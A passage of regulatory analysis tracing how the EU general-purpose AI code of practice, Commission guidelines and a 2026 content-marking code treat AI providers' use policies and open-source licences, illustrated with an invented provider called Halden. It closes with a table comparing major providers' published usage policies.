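The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, after the Act's 2 May deadline. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to pushback from several stakeholders. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani kept the fields on use policies and intended uses word for word. They made the form optional, but signatories must still document all the information in it.

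The AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers are all entitled to the answers in both fields. Signatories should make them available to downstream providers proactively, but to authorities only on request. The public is not entitled to the answers. Signatories must publish contact details for requesting the documentation, and the drafters encourage them to consider disclosing more. The working link to the policy from the first draft has therefore returned only as one of three possible answers, in a document that the provider may keep private.

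The drafters also shortened the retention period, which now ends ten years after the provider places the model on the market. For a model that stays on sale for four years, the period is four years shorter than under the third draft.

The final code gave downstream providers a firmer right to information about the model. The third draft committed signatories to supply, in a "timely manner", any further information that downstream providers needed to understand the model and comply with the Act. Under the final code, downstream providers have to request this information, but signatories must normally supply it within 14 days. If the code's documentation measures applied to Halden, the recruitment firm could ask whether Halden had tested the model on Polish CVs and expect an answer within two weeks. For a firm that knows what to ask, this partly replaces the old element on high-risk uses. It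 does not replace the elements on warnings or account closures, because those concern how Halden treats its customers rather than the model's capabilities or limitations.

The licence field also changed. Authorities can ask for the licence itself, but downstream providers are told only its type. The field's examples put licences that restrict use "to ensure ethical use" in a different category from free and open-source ones, a distinction the Commission adopted in its guidelines the same month.

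### From a ban to a notice

The third draft no longer required signatories to have a use policy, but most of them still had to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in a use policy, terms and conditions or an equivalent document. Peukert and Castets-Renard, who wrote the draft's copyright section, created this requirement, Measure I.2.5, by merging Measure 2.10 of the second draft with a measure on models that reproduce their training data. A closed provider could therefore truthfully report that it had no use policy, as long as its terms of service contained this ban. In both the third draft and the final code, copyright infringement is the only use that signatories specifically commit to prohibit.

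The drafters exempted models released under a free and open-source licence from the ban. Unlike the exemption from the documentation measures, this one covered models with systemic risk and did not depend on the conditions of Article 53(2). The difference is sensible because a model's capabilities may justify asking its provider for more documentation, but they don't make a contractual ban easier to combine with an open licence. Providers of these models still had to make reasonable efforts to stop them from memorising protected works to the point of repeatedly producing infringing output.

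COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the exemption. It argued that open-source providers could not add such a contractual limit, because their licences would then no longer qualify as open source.

In July the drafters replaced the full exemption for open-source providers with a small duty. Measure 1.4 of the final copyright chapter keeps the ban for other providers, but those that release a model under a free and open-source licence must instead alert users, in the accompanying documentation, that infringing uses are prohibited, "without prejudice to the free and open source nature of the license". COMMUNIA describes this as keeping the third draft's improvements. *EU's general purpose AI code*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes more exactly that the third draft had not applied the obligation to open-source AI at all. The final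 text is slightly stricter for open providers than the March draft, though much milder than the December one.

A notice is compatible with an open licence because it doesn't change what the licence permits. The licence covers only the licensor's own rights, and the notice reminds users of a limit that copyright law already sets. A contractual ban adds a promise from the user to the licensor, who can act if the user breaks it.

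Suppose someone downloads Halden's weights and uses the model to produce and sell close copies of a living novelist's books. If Halden has only posted a notice, the novelist can sue the downloader, but Halden has no claim. The downloader has broken copyright law without breaching the Apache 2.0 licence, and may keep using the model for other work. If Halden had put a ban in the licence, Halden could sue for breach too. Depending on the wording, it could also end the downloader's right to use the model, even for lawful work.

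A ban on illegal conduct can harm honest users, because they sometimes lose copyright cases. Countries draw the line between parody and infringement in different places, and a satirist who misjudged it would face a claim from the model's provider as well as one from the copyright holder. To have much effect, the ban would also have to bind everyone who later received a copy of the model, so anyone who redistributed it would have to pass on the ban. They need not pass on a notice in the same way. It is debatable whether a clause that only repeats the law would disqualify a licence as open source. COMMUNIA says it would, but gives no argument. The drafters did not have to decide, because they accepted a notice.

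The measure distinguishes between models but not between ways of releasing the same model, so it is unclear what it requires when a model is offered both as downloadable weights and through an API. Since Halden's model is available under Apache 2.0, Halden could argue that a notice is enough for its API customers as well. It would be safer to put the ban in the API terms and the notice beside the weights, which would add one sentence to each.

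The requirements developed as follows over the four versions:

| | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final code, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a signatory need a use policy? | Yes | Yes | No; a link, a copy or a statement that none exists | No; same three options |
| Does the code prescribe its content? | Yes, ten elements "at minimum" | Yes, ten "essential elements" | No, apart from the copyright ban | No, apart from the copyright ban |
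| Who is exempt from the documentation measures? | Nobody | Open providers under Article 53(2), except for models with systemic risk | Same as second draft | Same as second draft |
| What does the copyright measure ask about use? | Encourages contracts only with customers who promise to prevent repeated output similar to protected works; smaller companies exempt | A ban on infringing uses in a policy, terms or similar document | The same ban, except for models under free and open-source licences | The same ban; for models under free and open-source licences, a notice instead |

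The copyright ban does not have to appear in a use policy, so even this requirement does not oblige a provider to write one.

### Usage terms and systemic risk

The final code places further commitments on providers of the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out these commitments, mentions usage terms only twice, each time as an example.

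One reference to usage restrictions is in Measure 4.2, which applies when a provider finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable. The provider must take steps to make the risks acceptable before it goes ahead. As necessary, it must withhold, withdraw or recall the model, or restrict its availability, for instance by "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions". It must also implement safety or security mitigations and assess the risks again, so it cannot solve the problem just by rewriting its terms. New terms would not apply to weights that people have already downloaded under an irrevocable licence, though the provider could apply them to later versions.

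The other reference is in Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release. It lists eleven example methods, one of which is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and resulting incidents. Signatories must take the examples into account but need not adopt each one.

The third draft apparently went further than the final code on monitoring. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues for lighter duties on model providers, objected to a measure that it read as requiring providers to monitor deployment, either to detect breaches of use restrictions or as part of their own AI systems. The paper asked the drafters to encourage a range of techniques instead. In the final code, looking for breaches is optional, but providers that build their own AI systems on a model must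 still monitor the model in those systems.

The eight examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 also omit use policies. They include filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The measure requires mitigations to be sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them, for example by fine-tuning or jailbreaking the model. A rule that works only if the user chooses to follow it would fail that test, which probably explains the omission. The list is open-ended, but a provider would struggle to justify naming its use policy as its main protection against biological weapons.

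Samwald and colleagues instead collect information about use through a report to the AI Office. In it, the provider must describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, and list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions. The list describes how the model should behave and imposes no duty on users, though it may resemble a list of unacceptable uses.

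The chapter also limits how far providers can enforce their policies. For most models with systemic risk, signatories must give independent external evaluators free access and must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet five conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the provider's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. A provider therefore could not close such an evaluator's account for sending test requests that its use policy forbids. This partly answers researchers' complaint about losing their accounts, but the chapter protects only evaluators whom the provider has admitted, not people who test the model from ordinary accounts.

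### Deleted, not recommended

CDT Europe had asked the drafters to present the ten elements as desirable instead of required. They could have done so with a small change of wording, as they did elsewhere in the third draft, where a commitment to publish a summary of the provider's copyright policy became something that signatories "are encouraged" to do. Instead they removed the appendix, and the final code contains no advice on what a use policy should cover.

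The drafters gave no specific reason. Closer alignment with the Act explains why they stopped requiring the elements, since the annexes mention use policies without setting any standard for them. But a recommendation adds no duty, so alignment doesn't explain why they stopped recommending the elements too. Simplicity is a better explanation, because a ten-part appendix fits poorly with a form of short fields, and providers had complained about the length of the code. Some may also have feared that customers and authorities would treat an official recommendation as the minimum and ask why a provider had left out element 7. That fear is reasonable, but it applies equally to the many encouragements that the drafters kept.

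The form keeps parts of the three elements on intended, acceptable and unacceptable uses. A provider can give this information without any control over its users, so the drafters kept some of what suits open weights and removed what does not. This was close to the right result for open providers outside the exemption. They no longer have to describe warnings and account closures that could never happen. The main fault is that they can also avoid the useful questions.

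The result is worse for hosted models. A recruitment firm that sends applicants' CVs to Halden's servers needs to know whether Halden's staff read them and what could make the firm lose its account. Halden can answer both questions. The second draft would have required it to, unless the exemption applied, but the final code does not even recommend it. The drafters took the argument that providers cannot enforce a policy on downloaded weights and applied its conclusion to companies that can see every request.

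A small provider writing its first policy also lost a checklist. The list omitted an appeals process, among other faults, but correcting it would have been easier than starting from scratch.

### Who objected, and to what

Several groups criticized the third draft for requiring too little. CAIDP complained that providers had to disclose only "contact details" and that any meaningful information on data, models and governance was optional. That was true of public disclosure, but the draft did commit signatories to giving the documentation to authorities and downstream providers. CAIDP recommended replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout. In the passage on public disclosure, that change alone would have achieved little, because signatories would have committed only to "consider whether" they could publish the information.

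BEUC, the European consumer organisation, accepted in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) that the Act limited what the drafters could ask for, but argued that it left ample room for stronger consumer protection. BEUC concentrated on transparency and the list of systemic risks. The improvements it acknowledged included the rule that providers keep the form for ten years after withdrawing a model. The drafters weakened that rule in July.

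Neither CAIDP's nor BEUC's summary of its comments mentions use policies, although CAIDP had asked for an explicit definition of them in the first round and the third draft still lacked one. Their general arguments are still relevant to these policies. If signatories had to publish their documentation, the public would see either the link to the policy or the admission that none exists. BEUC's point about the room the Act leaves would also support recommending the elements on monitoring, warnings and account closures, which protect users more than a list of prohibitions does.

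Other complaints had little to do with use policies. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the list of risks providers must assess left out risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. CDT's European branch had asked for the elements to be optional, so an organisation could want a stricter code on risk without wanting a mandatory use policy. COMMUNIA criticised the weaker rules on publishing copyright information but praised the treatment of open-source licences.

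Those who welcomed the changes were more likely to mention use policies directly. The OSI, which had written to the chairs after the second draft, praised both the end of the mandatory policy and the exemption from the copyright ban. The paper in the German lobby register welcomed the "stronger alignment of the Transparency Section with the AI Act" in general terms. It still proposed cutting or narrowing several parts of the form, including those on unusual model architecture, synthetic training data and the computing power needed to run a model, but suggested no change to the fields on use.

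COMMUNIA's explanation for the weaker copyright provisions, that the code's commitments can go only as far as providers are willing to sign, may also apply to use policies. Open-source groups raised a specific objection on use policies, and the published summaries from critics on the other side did not defend the ten elements. This omission is only weak evidence that the elements were worthless, because in March 2025 those critics were trying to stop the assessment of risks such as discrimination from becoming optional, and a checklist for terms of use was a small matter by comparison.

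## Commission guidance and later codes on licence and usage terms, 2025 to 2026

In the final code, both the exemption from the documentation measures and the lighter copyright duty depend on whether a model's licence is free and open-source, but the code does not specify which licences qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days later, on 18 July 2025, address this question. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

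### What a licence may restrict

Under section 4.2.1 of the guidelines, a licence must give everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A provider whose licence withholds any of these rights loses the exemption. The Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
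- a restriction that depends on the number of users, such as a duty to obtain another licence above a certain number per month;
- a duty to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

None of these examples concerns harmful use, and two paragraphs of the section conflict on that subject. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use without any restrictions except those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms. Under paragraph 84, the licence must "generally" permit use for any purpose, but the licensor may add safety terms if they are specific and reasonably restrict use in applications or domains that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must also be proportionate to that risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups.

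Paragraph 84 is better read as an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. But a cautious lawyer would hesitate to rely on that reading, because the European Commission, in its online answers to common questions, requires a "truly free and open-source license" and does not mention safety terms. The code's documentation form also has a separate category for ethical-use licences, which is another reason to hesitate.

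If the exception holds, the Commission's idea of open source is wider than the Open Source Initiative's. A licence that forbids using a model to attack power stations breaks rule 6 of the Open Source Definition, but could still qualify under the Act. Applied to clauses that providers often write, the Commission's test would probably give these results:

| Clause in the licence | Exemption | Reason |
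|---|---|---|
| No use to plan attacks on infrastructure | Probably kept | Specific, with a serious risk to public safety |
| No use for practices that the AI Act bans | Probably kept | Protects fundamental rights and removes no lawful use |
| No political campaigning | Doubtful | Some campaigning threatens rights, but the clause bans all of it |
| No "harmful or offensive" content | Doubtful | Too vague, and covers speech that carries little risk |
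| No training of competing models on the output | Probably lost | Protects the provider's business |

### Conditions outside the licence

Three other parts of the guidelines affect how an open provider can present its rules, and they settle some questions about Halden, the invented provider with a paid API and freely downloadable weights.

The first is monetisation. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it offers the model only on its own platform and users must pay for access. Optional paid services are acceptable as long as people can still obtain and use the model freely. The European Commission gives premium versions and support as examples. It does not mention a paid API for the same model, but Halden's API seems to fit the rule because nobody has to buy it to use the weights, so Halden probably keeps its exemption. Because the exemption applies to the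 model, Halden would also not have to give the documentation to its paying API customers, even though it could easily tell them how it monitors their use.

The second is personal data. The Commission treats requiring personal data in exchange for the model as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. This complicates the acknowledgement, the tenth element of the first draft. Halden can ask downloaders to tick a box confirming that they have read its advice. If it also records their names and employers to prove who agreed, it has to show that it needs the records for security. It would lose the exemption if it passed them to its sales team. The Commission allows reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, if they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

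The third condition is publishing information on "model usage", which Article 53(2) leaves undefined. The guidelines require at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. They do not mention forbidden uses, so an open provider does not need a use policy to qualify. But a provider that posts only weights and a licence file does not meet the condition. If Halden's model performs poorly in Polish, Halden should say so publicly, because that would help the recruitment firm that wants to rank Polish applicants more than most lists of prohibitions would.

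### Apache 2.0, OpenRAIL and Llama

Apache 2.0 passes the licence test because it permits any use and lets people release modified versions under other terms, including closed ones, which is what the Commission expects of a free licence. Its patent clause does not resemble any of the examples of disqualifying terms, and the Commission accepts that open-source licences come with terms and conditions.

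The OpenRAIL licences are harder to classify. They fail under paragraph 80 alone because they forbid listed uses, but under paragraph 84 the answer depends on each clause. The ban on exploiting or harming minors in BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence easily meets that paragraph's conditions. The licence also forbids using the model to provide medical advice, with no exception for a hospital that has tested its system and has doctors check the results. A ban this broad is hard to call proportionate, particularly as EU law allows medical AI that meets its safety rules. The disclosure clause has a similar problem because it also lacks exceptions.

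The guidelines do not address licences in which most clauses pass and one fails. Since a licence must grant every right, a single excessive clause may disqualify it. Two other terms in the BigScience licences are hard to reconcile with the guidelines. BigScience reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, but paragraph 80 requires the provider to guarantee that it will not use its intellectual property to restrict use. BigScience also requires licensees to pass the restrictions on to their own users, but under paragraph 82 recipients should be able to release modified versions under different terms, apart from the conditions that paragraph 80 allows. The Commission may have meant to let safety terms carry over to modified versions too, but paragraph 82 does not refer to paragraph 84.

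A provider that needs certainty should therefore assume that a standard OpenRAIL licence does not qualify. A shorter licence that forbids only a few clearly defined and seriously harmful uses would have a better chance of qualifying. The guidelines thus only partly resolve CDT Europe's question about RAIL-style licences.

Meta's Llama licence clearly does not qualify for the exemption. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which is almost exactly the Commission's third example. Meta also withholds rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models (those that handle images as well as text) from people domiciled in the EU and companies based there, which is hard to reconcile with a right of access for anyone interested. Deleting the long use policy that the licence incorporates would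 not make it qualify, because the user threshold and the EU restriction would remain.

### What a restriction costs

A provider that loses the exemption must prepare the documentation in both annexes and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Suppose a university laboratory in Canada releases two identical models below the threshold for systemic risk, one under Apache 2.0 and the other under an OpenRAIL licence that does not qualify for the exemption. The laboratory must appoint a representative and keep up-to-date documentation, including its use policy, only for the second model. It has these extra duties even though the second model is no more dangerous than the first and its licence prohibits misuse.

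The Commission's reasons for the exemption explain this result but do not fully justify it. The Commission argues that open models support research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and information on usage already provides a high level of transparency. The first argument can support treating the two licences differently, because restrictions hinder some researchers and companies. But the laboratory publishes the same information about both models, so the transparency argument does not support the distinction.

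A provider that wrongly believes its licence makes it exempt can now be fined. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require measures up to a recall, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may reduce a fine if a provider has kept its commitments under the code, but this doesn't help a provider that never prepared its documents because it thought it was exempt.

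These rules probably discourage small open providers from writing use restrictions into their licences. Meta can prepare the documents easily, but a research group without a legal department cannot, and the easiest way to avoid arguments about proportionality is to have no use restrictions. It is not known whether many providers have changed their licences for this reason. Chae and colleagues counted Apache 2.0 models, but a single count cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from the licence's long-standing popularity. A better test would compare how the same developers licensed comparable models before and after July 2025.

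The rules do not discourage providers from publishing advice outside the licence, and Halden can impose any policy on its API customers without changing the terms for the weights. Nor do they discourage licence restrictions on models with systemic risk, because providers of those models must provide the documentation whatever the licence permits. The rules may improve the restrictions that remain, since a provider that wants both a binding policy and the exemption has to define the risk it is worried about and forbid no more than necessary. That would rule out many of the vague and commercial clauses that Klyman found in existing policies.

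Companies that adapt open models will rarely face this choice. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If Halden trained its model on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the recruitment firm fine-tunes it once on 100,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, the firm uses about one hundred-thousandth of the original computation. The firm therefore does not become a provider of the model, though it still has duties as the provider of its recruitment system.

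### Excluding the EU market

Usage terms can also determine who counts as a model's provider. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The European Commission considers that the developer has placed the model on the EU market and has a provider's duties, even if it never dealt with a European customer. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into systems meant for the EU, the software company becomes the provider instead.

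This makes the scope clause of a use policy unusually powerful. On the guidelines' wording, a clear written exclusion is enough, because they do not require the developer to block European internet addresses or check where its customers sell. The exclusion moves the duties to a company that did not train the model and may know little about its training data. The software company might be unable to write the documentation, and would do better to choose another model.

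However, the exclusion has to be complete. Meta's terms for Llama 4 still allow people in the EU to use products that contain the multimodal models, so an American company could build a photo assistant on Llama 4 and offer it in France without breaching those terms. Meta would therefore probably remain the model's provider. Such a clause would not help Halden, because Halden itself already offers its model in the EU.

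### Excluding high-risk uses

A written exclusion carries less weight for high-risk uses. The AI Act imposes strict duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, add contracts, terms of service and usage policies to this evidence.

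The draft concerns AI systems, so it would not apply to Halden's model alone. But suppose Halden also sells a chat assistant to offices. If Halden advertises the assistant for any task at work and no document limits its use, the Commission would consider recruitment part of the intended purpose, because ranking CVs is feasible and easy to foresee. Halden would be the provider of a high-risk system even if it had never mentioned recruitment.

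Halden's terms could prohibit customers from using the assistant for recruitment. The European Commission considers such a clause insufficient if the provider's examples or general presentation promote the excluded use, as a video on Halden's website of a manager sorting job applications with the assistant would. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

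If Halden does this and a customer ranks applicants anyway, the responsibility may move to the customer. Under Article 25(1), someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) goes further, arguing that the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose tool. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the purpose by what the provider intends, and with the draft, under which a provider's silence can make its own system high-risk. The firm's view holds only where the provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses from the product's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when ordinary use amounts to a change of purpose.

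Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help the new one with information and technical access. A written exclusion removes this duty if it clearly specifies that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A provider therefore has a reason to exclude high-risk uses even when it could safely support them, and a customer that makes the change anyway gets less help making its system safe.

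These incentives conflict with the open-source exemption. A company that sells an AI system benefits from excluding every high-risk use. An open provider that puts the same exclusion in its model licence may lose its exemption, because a ban on all recruitment, credit and education tools covers many uses that the Act allows with safeguards. The conflict is limited, however, because a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider says about it, even if the statement doesn't bind users. An open provider can therefore state in its instructions that a system is unsuitable for recruitment without adding that restriction to the licence.

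The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Excluding prohibited practices

Breaches of the bans in Article 5, such as the one on social scoring, carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. According to law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to clearly exclude prohibited practices in their terms. An AI company that sells a chat assistant should therefore forbid customers from using it for social scoring, even if the company has never advertised that use.

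Again, a contract clause is not sufficient. Providers should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose, and should adopt safeguards against foreseeable misuse. According to Freshfields, the Commission expects the contract to exclude prohibited practices, give appropriate information to the organisations that use the system, and include provisions on human oversight. The product should also have safeguards, which customers must not bypass. If a provider knows that employers are using its video assistant to read their workers' emotions, it can't rely on a clause in its terms.

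The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants responsibilities to be proportionate, taking into account who in the supply chain is best placed to prevent harm. A company that hosts its system can detect and block some prohibited uses, whereas one that releases its system for download can mainly add safeguards beforehand and warn users. The commentary, written about a year after the guidelines, found no announced enforcement action under Article 5, so no authority had yet shown how it would weigh a provider's terms against its safeguards.

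The guidelines are non-binding and concern AI systems, not models on their own, but they give most companies with a general-purpose product a practical reason to have at least a short use policy. The code of practice does not require one. The guidelines say providers should forbid the practices listed in Article 5, whereas the second draft of the code looked for prohibitions beyond those.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

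In June 2026, a second code of practice made a usage term mandatory for its signatories. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply with Article 50, which requires providers to mark the output of generative AI systems in a machine-readable form. The code is voluntary, like the one for general-purpose models, but national market surveillance authorities monitor compliance with it.

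The drafters define their verbs, which avoids the confusion over "should" in the first draft of the earlier code. "Will" introduces a mandatory measure, "encouraged" a recommended but voluntary one, and "may" an option. Under Measure 1.2, signatories "will" use a use policy, terms and conditions or the system's documentation to prohibit the intentional removal of metadata marks, or tampering with them. The ban is therefore mandatory, but it does not have to appear in a use policy. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026), a commentary from a standards body for the news media, interprets the measure as requiring the ban in terms and conditions, but a signatory could put it in the documentation instead.

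The ban covers only metadata, which here means a signed record attached to the file stating that AI produced or altered the content. Signatories must generally also add an invisible watermark, a pattern within the content itself, but they do not have to forbid people to remove it. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, the first draft had recommended a ban on altering or removing watermarks. The drafters may have considered this less necessary in the final version because a watermark should be difficult to separate from the content. Signatories may not offer or promote tools for circumventing either kind of mark.

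The term would rarely matter for a text model like Halden's. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so someone who copies an answer into an email has nothing to remove. The term matters more for images. The provider of an image generator can close a customer's account if it finds out that the customer stripped the metadata from a fake photograph of a politician. The measure also tells signatories to prohibit removal by "any other third party", but the provider has no contract with a stranger who finds the picture online and strips its metadata.

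Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed" and do not hold signatories responsible for what third parties do. They required the term anyway, although open-source groups had cited this weakness in arguing against the ten elements. The requirement is reasonable because the marking code, unlike the elements on warnings and account closures, requires one specific sentence that any provider can write truthfully, and honest users may follow it.

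Providers of systems or models under a free and open-source licence have a lighter duty here too. They only have to alert users to "this best practice" in the documentation, without changing the licence. The final copyright chapter takes almost the same approach, but there providers must alert users that infringing uses are prohibited. The softer wording suits the marking code because the duty to mark content falls on the provider of the AI system, whereas copyright law binds everyone. Neither measure makes an exception for models with systemic risk.

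The marking code also contains two ideas that the ten elements lacked or handled badly. First, it exempts legitimate purposes such as security audits and research from the ban on removing metadata, so a researcher who tests how easily marks can be removed does not break the provider's terms. Second, it makes its record-keeping requirements conditional, as the second draft of the earlier code did for monitoring. Signatories may keep logs of their system's output to help identify it later, but if they do, they must let users see the logging policy and control what data the provider records, how it stores them and for how long. The drafters add that this creates no general commitment to monitor prompts.

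Large companies accepted these terms. The European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists 103 signatories to the part for providers as of 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate. The list qualifies COMMUNIA's point about providers' willingness to sign. It indicates that a mandatory usage term does not by itself deter them, at least when the term is short, tied to a duty in the Act and adjusted for open licences. It is weaker evidence about the longer elements on monitoring and sanctions, which would require companies to disclose much more about how they treat their customers.

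## The policies providers publish in 2026, measured against the ten elements

Neither EU code specifies what a use policy should contain, apart from single clauses on copyright and metadata. The policies in force in late 2026 therefore show fairly well which of the ten elements companies include by choice.

Four well-known policies govern hosted models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since 17 December 2024. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) dates from 28 November 2025 and was updated in June and September 2026. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) rates both updates as minor, and the September one added only navigation and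 language options.

Three more policies cover open-weight models. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is undated. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to Gemma models older than Gemma 4. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* accompanies the two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025.

In the table, "partly" means the policy touches on an element but omits details that the first draft asked for. "Elsewhere" means another of the provider's documents covers the element. "No" means only that the policy itself doesn't cover it; the provider's general terms may still settle matters such as the governing law.

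| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Mistral | Llama 4 | Older Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | Dec 2024 | Nov 2025 | Undated | Feb 2024 | Aug 2025 |
| 1. Purpose | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| 2. Scope | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Intended uses and users | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Acceptable uses, including high-risk ones | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
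| 5. Unacceptable uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 6. Security rules for users | Partly | Elsewhere | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Monitoring and privacy | Partly | Partly | Elsewhere | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Warnings and suspension | Partly | Partly | Elsewhere | Partly | No | Elsewhere | No |
| 9. Termination and applicable law | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Elsewhere | No |
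| 10. Acknowledgement | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Partly | Elsewhere | Partly |

### Scope, prohibitions and the missing intended uses

Every provider forbids some uses and gives at least some idea of what its rules cover. The lists of forbidden uses vary greatly in length. Google names twenty under four headings, Anthropic names several times as many, and the gpt-oss policy forbids only illegal use.

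Scope clauses have improved since the first draft. Anthropic states that its policy covers people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's product, a point many policies leave open. Mistral AI excludes its open-source models and any copy that runs on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Halden, the invented provider with an API and downloadable weights, would need almost exactly this clause. Google's policy is less helpful because it covers the products "that refer to this policy", so users have to check each product's terms.

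Mistral AI does not apply its exclusion consistently. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* quotes the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, in which the company "strictly prohibits" using its "models and products" for malicious code, disinformation and other purposes. Someone who runs the model on their own servers would find prohibitions in the card but an exclusion in the policy. The first two drafts of the code required these descriptions to be consistent, but the final code dropped both that requirement and the ten elements.

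None of the seven policies describes the intended uses and users. Companies put those descriptions in model cards and product documentation instead. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for an open-weight model from August 2026, for example, Meta explains that it built the model for autonomous tasks on consumer hardware. The drafters' appeal to "common practices" therefore does not support including this element in the policy. The information is useful, but it belongs in the description of the model, and a link from the policy would serve readers as well as a second copy.

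Open providers leave out more than they have to. None of the three open-weight policies warns against untested high-risk uses or gives security advice, though providers could do both without any control over their users.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

None of the open-weight policies mentions monitoring or warnings. The hosted providers all mention sanctions but give few details. Anthropic writes that it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access", without explaining which breach leads to which response. OpenAI warns that users may lose access "or experience other penalties". Mistral AI promises to close the account of anyone who generates child sexual abuse material or tries to, but for any other breach it may suspend or terminate access. Pandit and colleagues complained that nobody could tell which breach carried which penalty in the terms of late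 2025, and their complaint still largely applies a year later.

Other providers should copy Anthropic's statement that its filters may block a response, but "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". A novelist whose murder scene triggers a filter then knows that their account is not automatically at risk.

The policies contain almost nothing about privacy. Anthropic states that a team monitors use, and OpenAI states that it monitors use "with privacy safeguards in place", but neither policy specifies how long the company keeps the data or who reads it. OpenAI's *Business terms* come closer to addressing privacy because they limit the company's use of customers' content to providing the service, obeying the law and enforcing its policies.

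Google does not describe enforcement in its policy. A help page with nearly the same title, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and that users receive a notice with a link for appeals when Google confirms a violation. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the user's whole Google account, which could include their email. For developers, Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains that automated systems scan API traffic for breaches and that staff also look for misuse. A developer who wants the full picture must therefore read the policy, both of these pages and the API terms, all of which are clear enough but hard to find.

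None of the policies tells customers how to protect their API keys. OpenAI forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer keys, but that rule is in its business terms, not its usage policy. Anthropic's safety rules for physical equipment, such as independent limits on speed and force, come closest to the security protocols that the drafters wanted. Most of the other security clauses ban attacks on the provider's safeguards, so they are prohibitions rather than security protocols.

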